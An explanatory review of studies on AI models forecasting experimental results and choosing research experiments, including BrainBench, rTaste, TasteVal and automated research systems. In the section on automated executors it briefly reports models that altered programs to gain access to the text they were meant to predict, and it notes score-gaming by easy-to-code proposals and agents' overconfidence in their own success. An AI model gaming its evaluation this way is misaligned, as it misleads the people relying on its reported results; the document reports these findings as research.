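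The 15 models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts and 50% for guessing. Every model beat the experts' average, including some with only seven billion parameters. The experts had ten years of research experience on average, and each judged about six of these abstracts. Their score rose to 66.2% when only the answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise were counted.

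These models, such as Llama 2 and Galactica, date from 2022 and 2023. The method requires the probability of every token, which Luo and colleagues could calculate only because the models' weights were available. A closed model would have to give its choice in words, so its score would not be directly comparable. Among the models they tested, versions tuned for conversation scored about three points lower than their base versions.

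Fine-tuning one of the small models, Mistral 7B, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised its score by 3%, or about six more right answers out of 200. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their test compares the perplexity of the original abstracts before and after fine-tuning, not the number of right answers. Fine-tuning could also have lowered the perplexity of the altered abstracts, so the test doesn't show that the model got better at telling original abstracts from altered ones.

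### Memory and other clues

A model that had read the original abstracts in training would probably give them lower perplexity. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how much zlib, a compression program, could shrink it. A model has probably memorised a text if the text's perplexity is low even though zlib can't shrink it much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

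This check would probably miss an abstract that a model had read once. For models with known training data, scientific articles from the training data gave much the same results as articles from outside it. The researchers suspect that models keep only general patterns from an article they have read once.

Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones are more likely to have been in the training data in some form. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. This model still beat the experts.

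When the models saw only the sentences with the altered results, they did much worse, so they must also use the background and methods. However, scientists write an abstract after they know the results and may choose background that leads up to them, so an altered result may fit the rest of the abstract less well. The experts had the same clues, so this doesn't explain why they scored lower than the models. But nobody has a finished abstract when planning a study, so 81.4% may overstate how well these models would predict the results of a planned study.

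The models also seem to approach the task differently from people. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on text in reverse order, and they still did very well on BrainBench. Different models tended to find the same abstracts difficult (an average correlation of 0.75), but the correlation between models and experts was weak (0.15). This makes it useful to combine their judgments. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues did this for 100 further abstracts that GPT-4 had altered, and the combination did better than either the models or the experts alone.

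### Simulating the participants

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. All the experiments used nationally representative samples of Americans, and their researchers had registered their plans in advance. GPT-4 received a study's materials and the profile of an invented participant, including age, education and political party, and predicted that person's answers. The predicted effect is the difference between the average predicted answers under two conditions. For example, if simulated people who have read an article about floods rate a climate tax at 58 out of 100 on average, and those who haven't rate it at 52, the article's predicted effect is 6 points.

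GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. The later version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and makes a slightly weaker claim, that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, in which individual errors partly cancel. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory can't explain the whole result. Open models also did well.

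Predictions can correlate highly with results and still be far off on the size of the effects. If three articles change opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is twice too large. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that GPT-4 and people both overestimated effects by about a factor of two. Such forecasts can still help a team pick the most persuasive article, but they are dangerous for choosing a sample size, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A team that relied on a doubled forecast would recruit only a quarter of the people it needed.

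The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome, so knowing which topics produce large effects helps a forecaster less. The forecaster has to tell similar interventions apart, which is closer to what a team choosing an intervention needs to do.

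Other studies with models of that generation also had mixed results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings.

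GPT-4 was better at predicting the effects of single causes than of causes in combination. *The AI interviewer* cites Cui and colleagues' replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, for example when an article persuades young readers but not older ones.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

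Li and Ji (2026) argue in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* that it is misleading to check simulated participants by comparing their answers with those of real people, as researchers often do before using them. If simulated answers are 20 points too high in both the treatment and control groups, the estimated effect is still exactly right. If they are correct in the control group and 3 points too high in the treatment group, they look very realistic, but a true effect of 3 points is estimated as 6.

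Li and Ji tested the check on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. They compared three small models' predictions of each person's answers with those of two standard statistical methods fitted to real answers. The models' predictions were off by 24 to 26 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the statistical methods' 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the effects of the encouragement were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the statistical methods.

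The instructions that produced the most realistic individual answers, which included real answers from similar people, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For climate-friendly actions, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Part of the problem is that the simulated answers tie people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers.

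The three models were cheap even when they were new, so a current leading model might do better. Still, the argument applies to any model trained to give realistic answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In new studies, their best model's answers were 36% better aligned with the spread of human answers, but this alone doesn't show whether the model estimates effects more accurately.

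Some critics object to replacing human participants with language models at all. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* (2026) calls the practice unreliable and studies ways to use predictions alongside human data instead. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which findings from simulated data shape the next simulated data.

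### Economics experiments and models from 2026

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast effects without simulating participants. The models could not search the web, but they read the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, almost all of which were randomised trials. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something.

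Effects are measured in different units, so Vivalt converts them to standard deviations of the outcome. If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 is one point. The table gives the mean squared error on 862 questions from 21 papers whose results first appeared in or after May 2026, after all the models' stated cutoffs. Part of this error is chance variation in the measured effects, which no forecaster could predict. The last column gives the error after subtracting that part, for the 538 questions where this was possible.

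| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

All the models beat the two simple forecasts, and Astra's error without noise is less than half that of always predicting the average effect in the other papers. The five newer models have similar errors, so most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the rest. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Most effects in economics experiments are small, so even always predicting the average effect has a median error of only 0.082.

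The newer models' uncertainty estimates were also roughly accurate. Each forecast included a range meant to contain the measured effect 80% of the time. The ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the models and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1.

Registered plans are a fairer source than published comparisons of machine learning methods, whose authors usually want one method to do better. But the sample is still selective, because only 1,459 of the 14,103 possible questions from the plans had a usable result that matched the question closely enough. Vivalt also concentrated on detailed plans, whose results may be the easiest to forecast. Leaked results probably don't explain the models' success, because the models still beat the average effect after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best predicted. She didn't ask people to make the same forecasts,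 so the study can't show whether the models are better than economists.

### Forecasts and the choice of a study

In all these tests, someone had already chosen the question and designed the study. BrainBench also supplies the two possible results, so a model only has to recognise the right one. Estimating an effect is harder, but a team can't decide from the estimate alone whether the study is worth running.

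Suppose an education ministry will adopt a teaching programme if it raises test scores by at least 0.05 standard deviations, but can afford to test only one of two programmes. A model's 80% range for the effect is 0.15 to 0.25 for the first programme and −0.05 to 0.15 for the second. Testing the second is more useful, although its expected effect is smaller, because the result could easily change the ministry's decision. A trial of the first would probably confirm what the ministry already expects. The ministry still has to decide which programmes to consider and how large an effect would justify the cost.

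Vivalt similarly suggests that economists should concentrate on topics where the forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy. She also asks what the field gains from studies whose results a model can already predict well. In her data, forecasts with wider ranges had larger errors, so wide ranges can help to identify uncertain topics. But a range may also be wide because the planned trial is small and its result will be noisy, so a team that always chose the study with the widest range would favour badly designed studies.

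A confident forecast can also mislead. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may abandon a study because a model's prediction contradicts their own. Dropping the study is sometimes sensible, but the model may have learned an error from the literature, in which case running the study could lead to a breakthrough.

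## Agents that propose, forecast and rank their own experiments

In most of the forecasting tests so far, the model judged experiments that someone else had designed. Researchers also have to come up with experiments and decide which to run first. To test both skills in rTaste, Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, forecast the results and rank the experiments by how worth pursuing they were. Other agents then attempted every experiment, whatever its rank. The models proposed many worthwhile experiments, but there is little evidence that they could identify the best ones. TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests a related skill, choosing successive experiments to raise a score. The best model did this better than human experts.

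### Seven papers and 415 experiments

The seven papers are about language processing and came with code. They appeared between 3 August and 24 September 2026, so the agents could find little follow-up work to copy. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. Each model worked on every paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of four copies. In the team, two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts and a fourth turned them into a final set. Every attempt had to produce five experiments that one chip could run within 45 minutes. One attempt failed because the provider refused the requests, which left 83 attempts and 415 experiments.

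For each of five experiments, the agent wrote a registration that it could not change afterwards. Each registration contained a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, a method and a registered event, which is a measured number passing a threshold fixed in advance. The agent then gave the probability of each event and ranked the experiments. A fresh copy of the same model did the same forecasting and ranking task with only the paper and the registrations. If the agent had learned something useful from reading the code, searching the literature and designing the experiments, it should have done better than the copy.

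Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote and ran the code for every model's proposals, so that smaller models were not disadvantaged by weaker programming. Kanke then deleted the results and reran the code on a new machine, where 412 of the 415 experiments produced a number. Three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) audited the experiments. An experiment counts as sound if most auditors found that it followed its registration and gave valid evidence, and as valuable if their median rating for research value was at least 2 out of 3. It counts as new if neither of two additional model judges found close earlier work.

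### What the agents proposed

The auditors and novelty judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. A further review sorted the experiments by how they related to the paper and how obvious they were. To measure obviousness, three models estimated how many of ten researchers would think of each experiment after reading the paper. An experiment is non-obvious if at least two of the models estimated two or fewer and found no mention of it in the paper. It goes beyond the paper if it builds on the paper's work or opens a new direction, rather than, for example, checking a claim.

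Kanke measured obviousness in a second way. Each of the six models listed ten follow-ups using only the paper, and the novelty judges checked whether each proposed experiment was on one of these lists. The table shows each model's results as shares of all its experiments.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and non-obvious | On a list of obvious follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67% | 60% | 27% |
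| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 15% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 60% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 10% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27% | 19% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 11% | 17% | 47% |
| All | 47% | 30% | 44% |

Of the 194 good experiments, 73 were beyond the paper and non-obvious. The less obvious ideas were no worse than the rest. By a simple count, 58% of them were sound, valuable and new, compared with 42% of the other experiments. The difference may partly be because Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which proposed two thirds of the less obvious ideas, also did well overall.

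Reviewers judged that 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. Different models often had the same idea, so a laboratory that ran several of these agents would often pay for the same idea more than once. One paper presented a faster way to generate text and argued in an appendix that its method was correct. The four larger models made eight attempts on this paper, alone and as teams, and all eight began with the same check of that argument.

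Working as a team raised the number of sound, valuable and new experiments by 0.71 out of five on average, but the 95% interval (−0.10 to 1.52) includes zero. Teams also cost more, at $23.93 per attempt compared with $15.31. The gain in experiments was largest for the two smaller models, whose teams produced about one more such experiment per attempt at roughly the same cost.

### Strict thresholds and passing

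Whether an experiment's registered event occurs depends on the threshold that the agent chose, so it is an imperfect measure of the experiment's success. For one of the papers, four attempts tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three attempts had set the threshold at a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at eight points and failed.

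Agents can also make a test stricter by requiring one end of a confidence interval, not just the measured value, to pass the threshold. Suppose sorting the textbooks really adds six points to the arithmetic score, the standard error of the measured gain is two points, and the threshold is three points. If the measured gain only has to exceed three points, the experiment passes 93% of the time. If the lower end of the 95% interval has to exceed three, the measured gain must be at least 3 + 1.96 × 2, or about 6.9 points, and the experiment passes only 32% of the time.

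Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used confidence bounds in 122 of their 140 experiments, while the two larger Claude models used them in 5 of 135. This probably explains much of the difference in their pass rates. Among sound experiments, the event occurred 25% of the time for the two OpenAI models and 52% for the two Claude models. A ranking by pass rate would put Fable 5.1 first and Astra last, although Astra proposed slightly more good experiments.

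Failed experiments can also be informative. The reviewers found clear evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, in half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur. They found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of those whose event occurred.

### Forecasts of their own results

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the event rate of the other six papers. The fresh copies scored about 0.198. The 95% interval for this difference of 0.006 runs from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 in the copies' favour, so the agents' extra reading and search brought no measurable advantage. One likely reason is that the registrations had to be complete enough for another model to carry out, so the copies already had most of the relevant information.

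The base rate is an easy standard because it ignores how strict each model's thresholds are. The last column of the table gives a harder standard, the score from predicting a model's own event rate for all its experiments. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because nobody could know that rate exactly in advance.

| Model | Events that occurred | Agent | Fresh copy | Model's own event rate |
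|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.206 |
| All | 37% | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.218 |

This rough calculation removes nearly half of the agents' lead over the base rate. Five of the six models still did better than their own event rates, so they could tell to some extent which of their experiments would pass, while Luna did worse than its own rate. Astra's low score doesn't make it the best forecaster, because its events were rare and therefore easier to forecast. When judging all the models' experiments, Astra scored 0.179, hardly better than Opus 5.5 (0.181) and GPT-6.1 Sol (0.182).

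### Overconfidence about their own success

Earlier studies of coding tasks found that agents greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models from late 2025 attempted 100 programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then read the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had solved 35% of the tasks, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved 27%. Estimates made before the work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though the difference was not significant. Reading a plausible solution may have made the copies more confident without helping them judge whether it worked. Instructing them to look for bugs first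 reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

Experiencing failure only partly corrects models' overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could solve about half of the tasks and saw the result of each contract they accepted. Every model still overestimated its chances of success at the end. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, became more cautious and earned more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by getting much better at telling which tasks they could do.

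The agents in rTaste were less uniform. On average, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low, and the other four models gave ones that were too high. These models are newer, but they also answered a different question. A coding agent's forecast is about its own skill, whereas these agents forecast whether a hypothesis would pass a test that another model would run. They could also avoid overconfidence by setting a lower threshold for passing, which a coding agent can't do when someone else has written the tests for its code.

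### First choices

Kanke compared the experiment each agent ranked highest with the one the auditors ranked highest for research value after seeing the results. The two matched in 38% of attempts (about 32 of 83), while a random pick from five would match 20% of the time. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

However, always picking the experiment the agent wrote first would have worked almost as well. The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favourite three percentage points more often than the first-written experiments did (95% interval −8 to 15). There is also no evidence that the agents chose better than their fresh copies. With only seven papers, a useful advantage of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

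The agents may have matched the auditors without judging research value. They tended to write their most obvious experiments first. The first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of attempts, and the fifth in 35%. The agents then ranked the experiments largely in the order they had written them, and picked the first as their favourite in 47% of attempts. Their favourites passed 47% of the time, compared with 29% for the experiments they ranked last. The auditors preferred experiments that had passed, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. An agent that simply favoured experiments that were likely to pass would therefore often agree with the auditors.

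By the broader measure, the rankings were no help. The first choices were sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

### Model auditors and rankings without consequences

All the labels in rTaste come from language models, and two of the three auditors also proposed and ran experiments. Models from the same provider tended to rank experiments alike, so shared preferences could raise the agreement between agents and auditors. The auditors agreed moderately on research value (chance-corrected agreement of 0.56 to 0.69) but poorly on whether experiments had followed their registrations (0.09 to 0.32). Among the novelty judges, Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 of the experiments and GPT-6.1 Sol for 117.

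The auditors notice many serious faults. When another model inserted a defect into copies of ten experiments, a majority of the auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals. But this doesn't show that experts would find the same experiments valuable. No researchers proposed or ranked experiments under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether the agents' choices are worse than a person's. Kanke also ran each attempt only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between models.

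The rankings had no consequences either. The agents knew that all five experiments would run regardless of rank, and an agent with money for only one might rank them more carefully. Kanke suggests giving agents a budget to divide among their own experiments and letting them change their plans after the first results.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) studies a similar decision with candidates whose true values are known. Agents had a fixed number of noisy measurements and could test new candidates or repeat earlier tests. The amino acid names were scrambled so that the models could not answer from memory. The agents divided their measurements worse than simple scripted rules did. Giving them a list of untried candidates closed most of the gap between their final picks and those of one of the rules.

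### Eight tasks with a fixed budget

In TasteVal, every experiment uses up part of a fixed budget, so a bad choice leaves less for the others. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn have published only one example task, which is not among the eight. It involves choosing 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score is a small model's prediction error, averaged equally over the nine languages. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to find out whether repeating it is worse than using less Zulu, and which pages to discard.

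The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results without suggesting what to try next. A third model rejects descriptions that dictate the code or are too vague to carry out. The Researcher can use 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total. It receives a validation score after each experiment, but the final result is a hidden test score. Separating the roles doesn't seem to hold the models back, since Opus 4.8 did about as well directing the Coder as it did doing the whole task alone.

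Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting, and at least two experts attempted each task. They had the same Coder and budget as the models, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, while each model's score is an average over six attempts per task. This favours the experts, because the best of several attempts is likely to have benefited partly from luck.

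The compute multiplier compares a model's run with the expert baseline at the final score *s* of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = (expert's hours to reach *s*) / (model's hours to reach *s*)

The weaker side counts as needing all 40 hours. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A model's overall score is the geometric mean over runs and tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

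This comparison works badly for models far from the experts' level, because it cannot distinguish between two models that both fall below the expert's first result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the nearest of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0) and convert the result to a score relative to the experts. For example, if Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, a model 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 would score 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2.

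A second measure, the performance multiplier, does not include speed. It scales the final score so that 0 matches a deliberately weak solution and 1 matches the expert's result.

### Results against the experts

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time. The table shows some of the 20 models in the main comparison.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
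|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Human experts, best per task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

A multiplier of 2.30 means reaching the experts' final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. The advantage in final results is only 14%, but progress usually slows towards the end of a run, so a slightly better solution can take many more hours to reach. Of the three leading models, only Opus 5.5 has a compute-multiplier interval entirely above 1. That interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the human results were fixed, and other experts might have done better or worse.

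The trend also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, but the performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into a forecasting model of AI development, the probability that improvements in taste alone would make progress speed up by itself rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, for example, that models improve as fast at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, as at choosing experiments.

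An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. A laboratory could therefore run the model about 30 times for the cost of one expert run and keep the best result.

### Agreement and conflict between the two studies

Both studies found few radically new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature, and none contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions didn't either; 20% used a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed one of the parts. The lack of new directions in rTaste may therefore be due to the small size of the experiments rather than a weakness particular to language models.

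The studies also agree that Fable 5.1 does too little to account for noise. In the strongest human runs in TasteVal, people first measured how much the score varied between repeats, and later discarded any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. In rTaste, Fable 5.1 required a confidence bound to pass the threshold in only one of 70 experiments, compared with 59 of 70 for Astra.

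The results on choosing experiments seem to conflict. Models outperformed experts in TasteVal, but in rTaste their rankings did not measurably improve on the order in which they had written the experiments. One possible explanation is that a Researcher in TasteVal proposes about 24 experiments one after another and can correct a poor choice after seeing its result, while an agent in rTaste ranks all five experiments before any of them has run. Another is that TasteVal gives the Researcher a clear score to improve, and a model can be good at raising a score without being good at judging which questions are worth asking.

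A smaller test supports the second explanation. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation scores, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also did not attempt this version, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

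Accurate forecasts should also help an agent choose which experiments to run. When Jaffe and Sherburn kept Opus 5.0 from sitting idle between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

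Smith (2026) tested such habits more directly in *The Little Scientist*. An agent developing programs to find patterns in DNA had to state a hypothesis, predict its score and then explain any difference from the result. Removing these steps one at a time did not lower the scores. Seven of ten versions of the agent did no better than drawing separate programs from the same model and keeping the best. The highest-scoring version was given only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. The study covers one task, and the programs take little computing to test. Good predictions are more useful when each experiment takes hours of computing, as in TasteVal.

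## Research systems in use: automated search, finished papers and work inside laboratories

The agents that Kanke tested had to rank their experiments before seeing any results. Most research systems in use get results as they work and can drop ideas that fail. This makes their successes hard to interpret, because a system can find a good method either by choosing well or by trying many. For example, an agent whose ideas each have a 2% chance of beating some target will beat it 95% of the time if it tries 150 independent ideas. A researcher whose ideas each have a 20% chance has far better judgement, but will beat the target less often if they try only one.

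### Search guided by results

After the human execution trial, in which AI ideas lost much of their appeal once researchers carried them out, some of the same team built an "automated executor" to test ideas (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*). It takes a batch of ideas in plain language, and for each one a language model drafts ten versions of the necessary change to an existing program. The model can revise a draft that doesn't fit the program up to twice. The executor runs the first version that fits and returns a score. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same executor, says the scoring code is in a separate file that the system cannot change. The precaution matters because in early trials models several times altered the program in a way that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict.

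Si and colleagues used the executor on two tasks. One was to pretrain a small language model faster. The other was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Their first method of learning from the scores was evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed 50 ideas for the mathematics task or 80 for pretraining. After the first round, some of the new ideas had to combine the strengths of earlier ones that had beaten the starting program, and the rest had to differ from earlier attempts. The share of combinations started at half and grew.

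The search raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. That lead is weak evidence that the search did better, since it kept the best of 500 scores on the same validation questions. In pretraining, the search cut the time to reach a set level of performance from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard needed 2.1 minutes.

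The table compares the average idea in the mathematics search with the best one. Some ideas only change existing settings, such as the size of each training step, and others require new code.

| Model | Average, settings only | Average, new code | Best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | – | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.0% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |

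The average idea was usually worse than making no change, even though the models could see earlier results. The gains came from running hundreds of ideas and keeping the best. The winning idea was fairly modest. Sonnet found that GRPO worked better here without two of its usual corrections, and then tuned the settings.

The models made some use of the feedback. The best of 240 pretraining ideas that GPT-5 proposed over three rounds of search was clearly better than the best of 240 that it proposed without seeing any results. This is one comparison with one model. GPT-5 and Sonnet stopped improving early, and only Opus kept finding better ideas in later rounds.

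The scores also depend on which model writes the code. Sonnet got 84% of its own mathematics ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of Sonnet's ideas to run. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also help larger models or work on other data.

### Reinforcement learning and the loss of variety

Si and colleagues also used the executor's scores to train the model Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. In each round, the model wrote 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for pretraining, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. Ideas that failed to run scored zero. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The best idea matters more than the average in research, because a team needs only one that works very well.

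Even the higher average may not mean that the ideas were better. In pretraining, the score was 1 divided by the loss, a measure of prediction error, and the average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246. The starting program's loss of 3.255 gives a score of 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched the starting program, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would explain the whole gain. The model could have achieved that increase by learning to propose changes that are easy to code.

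The ideas fit this explanation. At the start, 51 of 128 pretraining ideas were variants of two simple changes: replacing one standard component with a similar one, and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 were. The model also came to reason less before answering. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured short reasoning. Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer output and penalising similar ideas. They stopped these trials early after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds.

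*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a related problem in automated loops that keep a change only if the score improves. Without outside guidance, such loops tend to settle into making small refinements to their current best version. The score alone isn't enough to decide when to abandon a direction or which result to examine more closely.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger project, in which agents worked on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small model. Before each attempt, an agent read a shared literature survey and the results so far, ranked a few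 candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its first choice. A monitoring model checked the code for rule-breaking. Training then took about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If the untrained model scores 0.60 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, a method that raises this to 0.80 achieves half of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean over the benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

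For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements are therefore not just luck on the visible benchmarks. (Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, which makes the agents' model, but they have published their code and benchmarks.)

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the behaviours. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which the organisers then built and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

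Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without testing them and could not revise them, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one is also partly due to luck. If the agents worked at a steady rate, they had probably already tested about 20 methods after 6.4 hours. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field.

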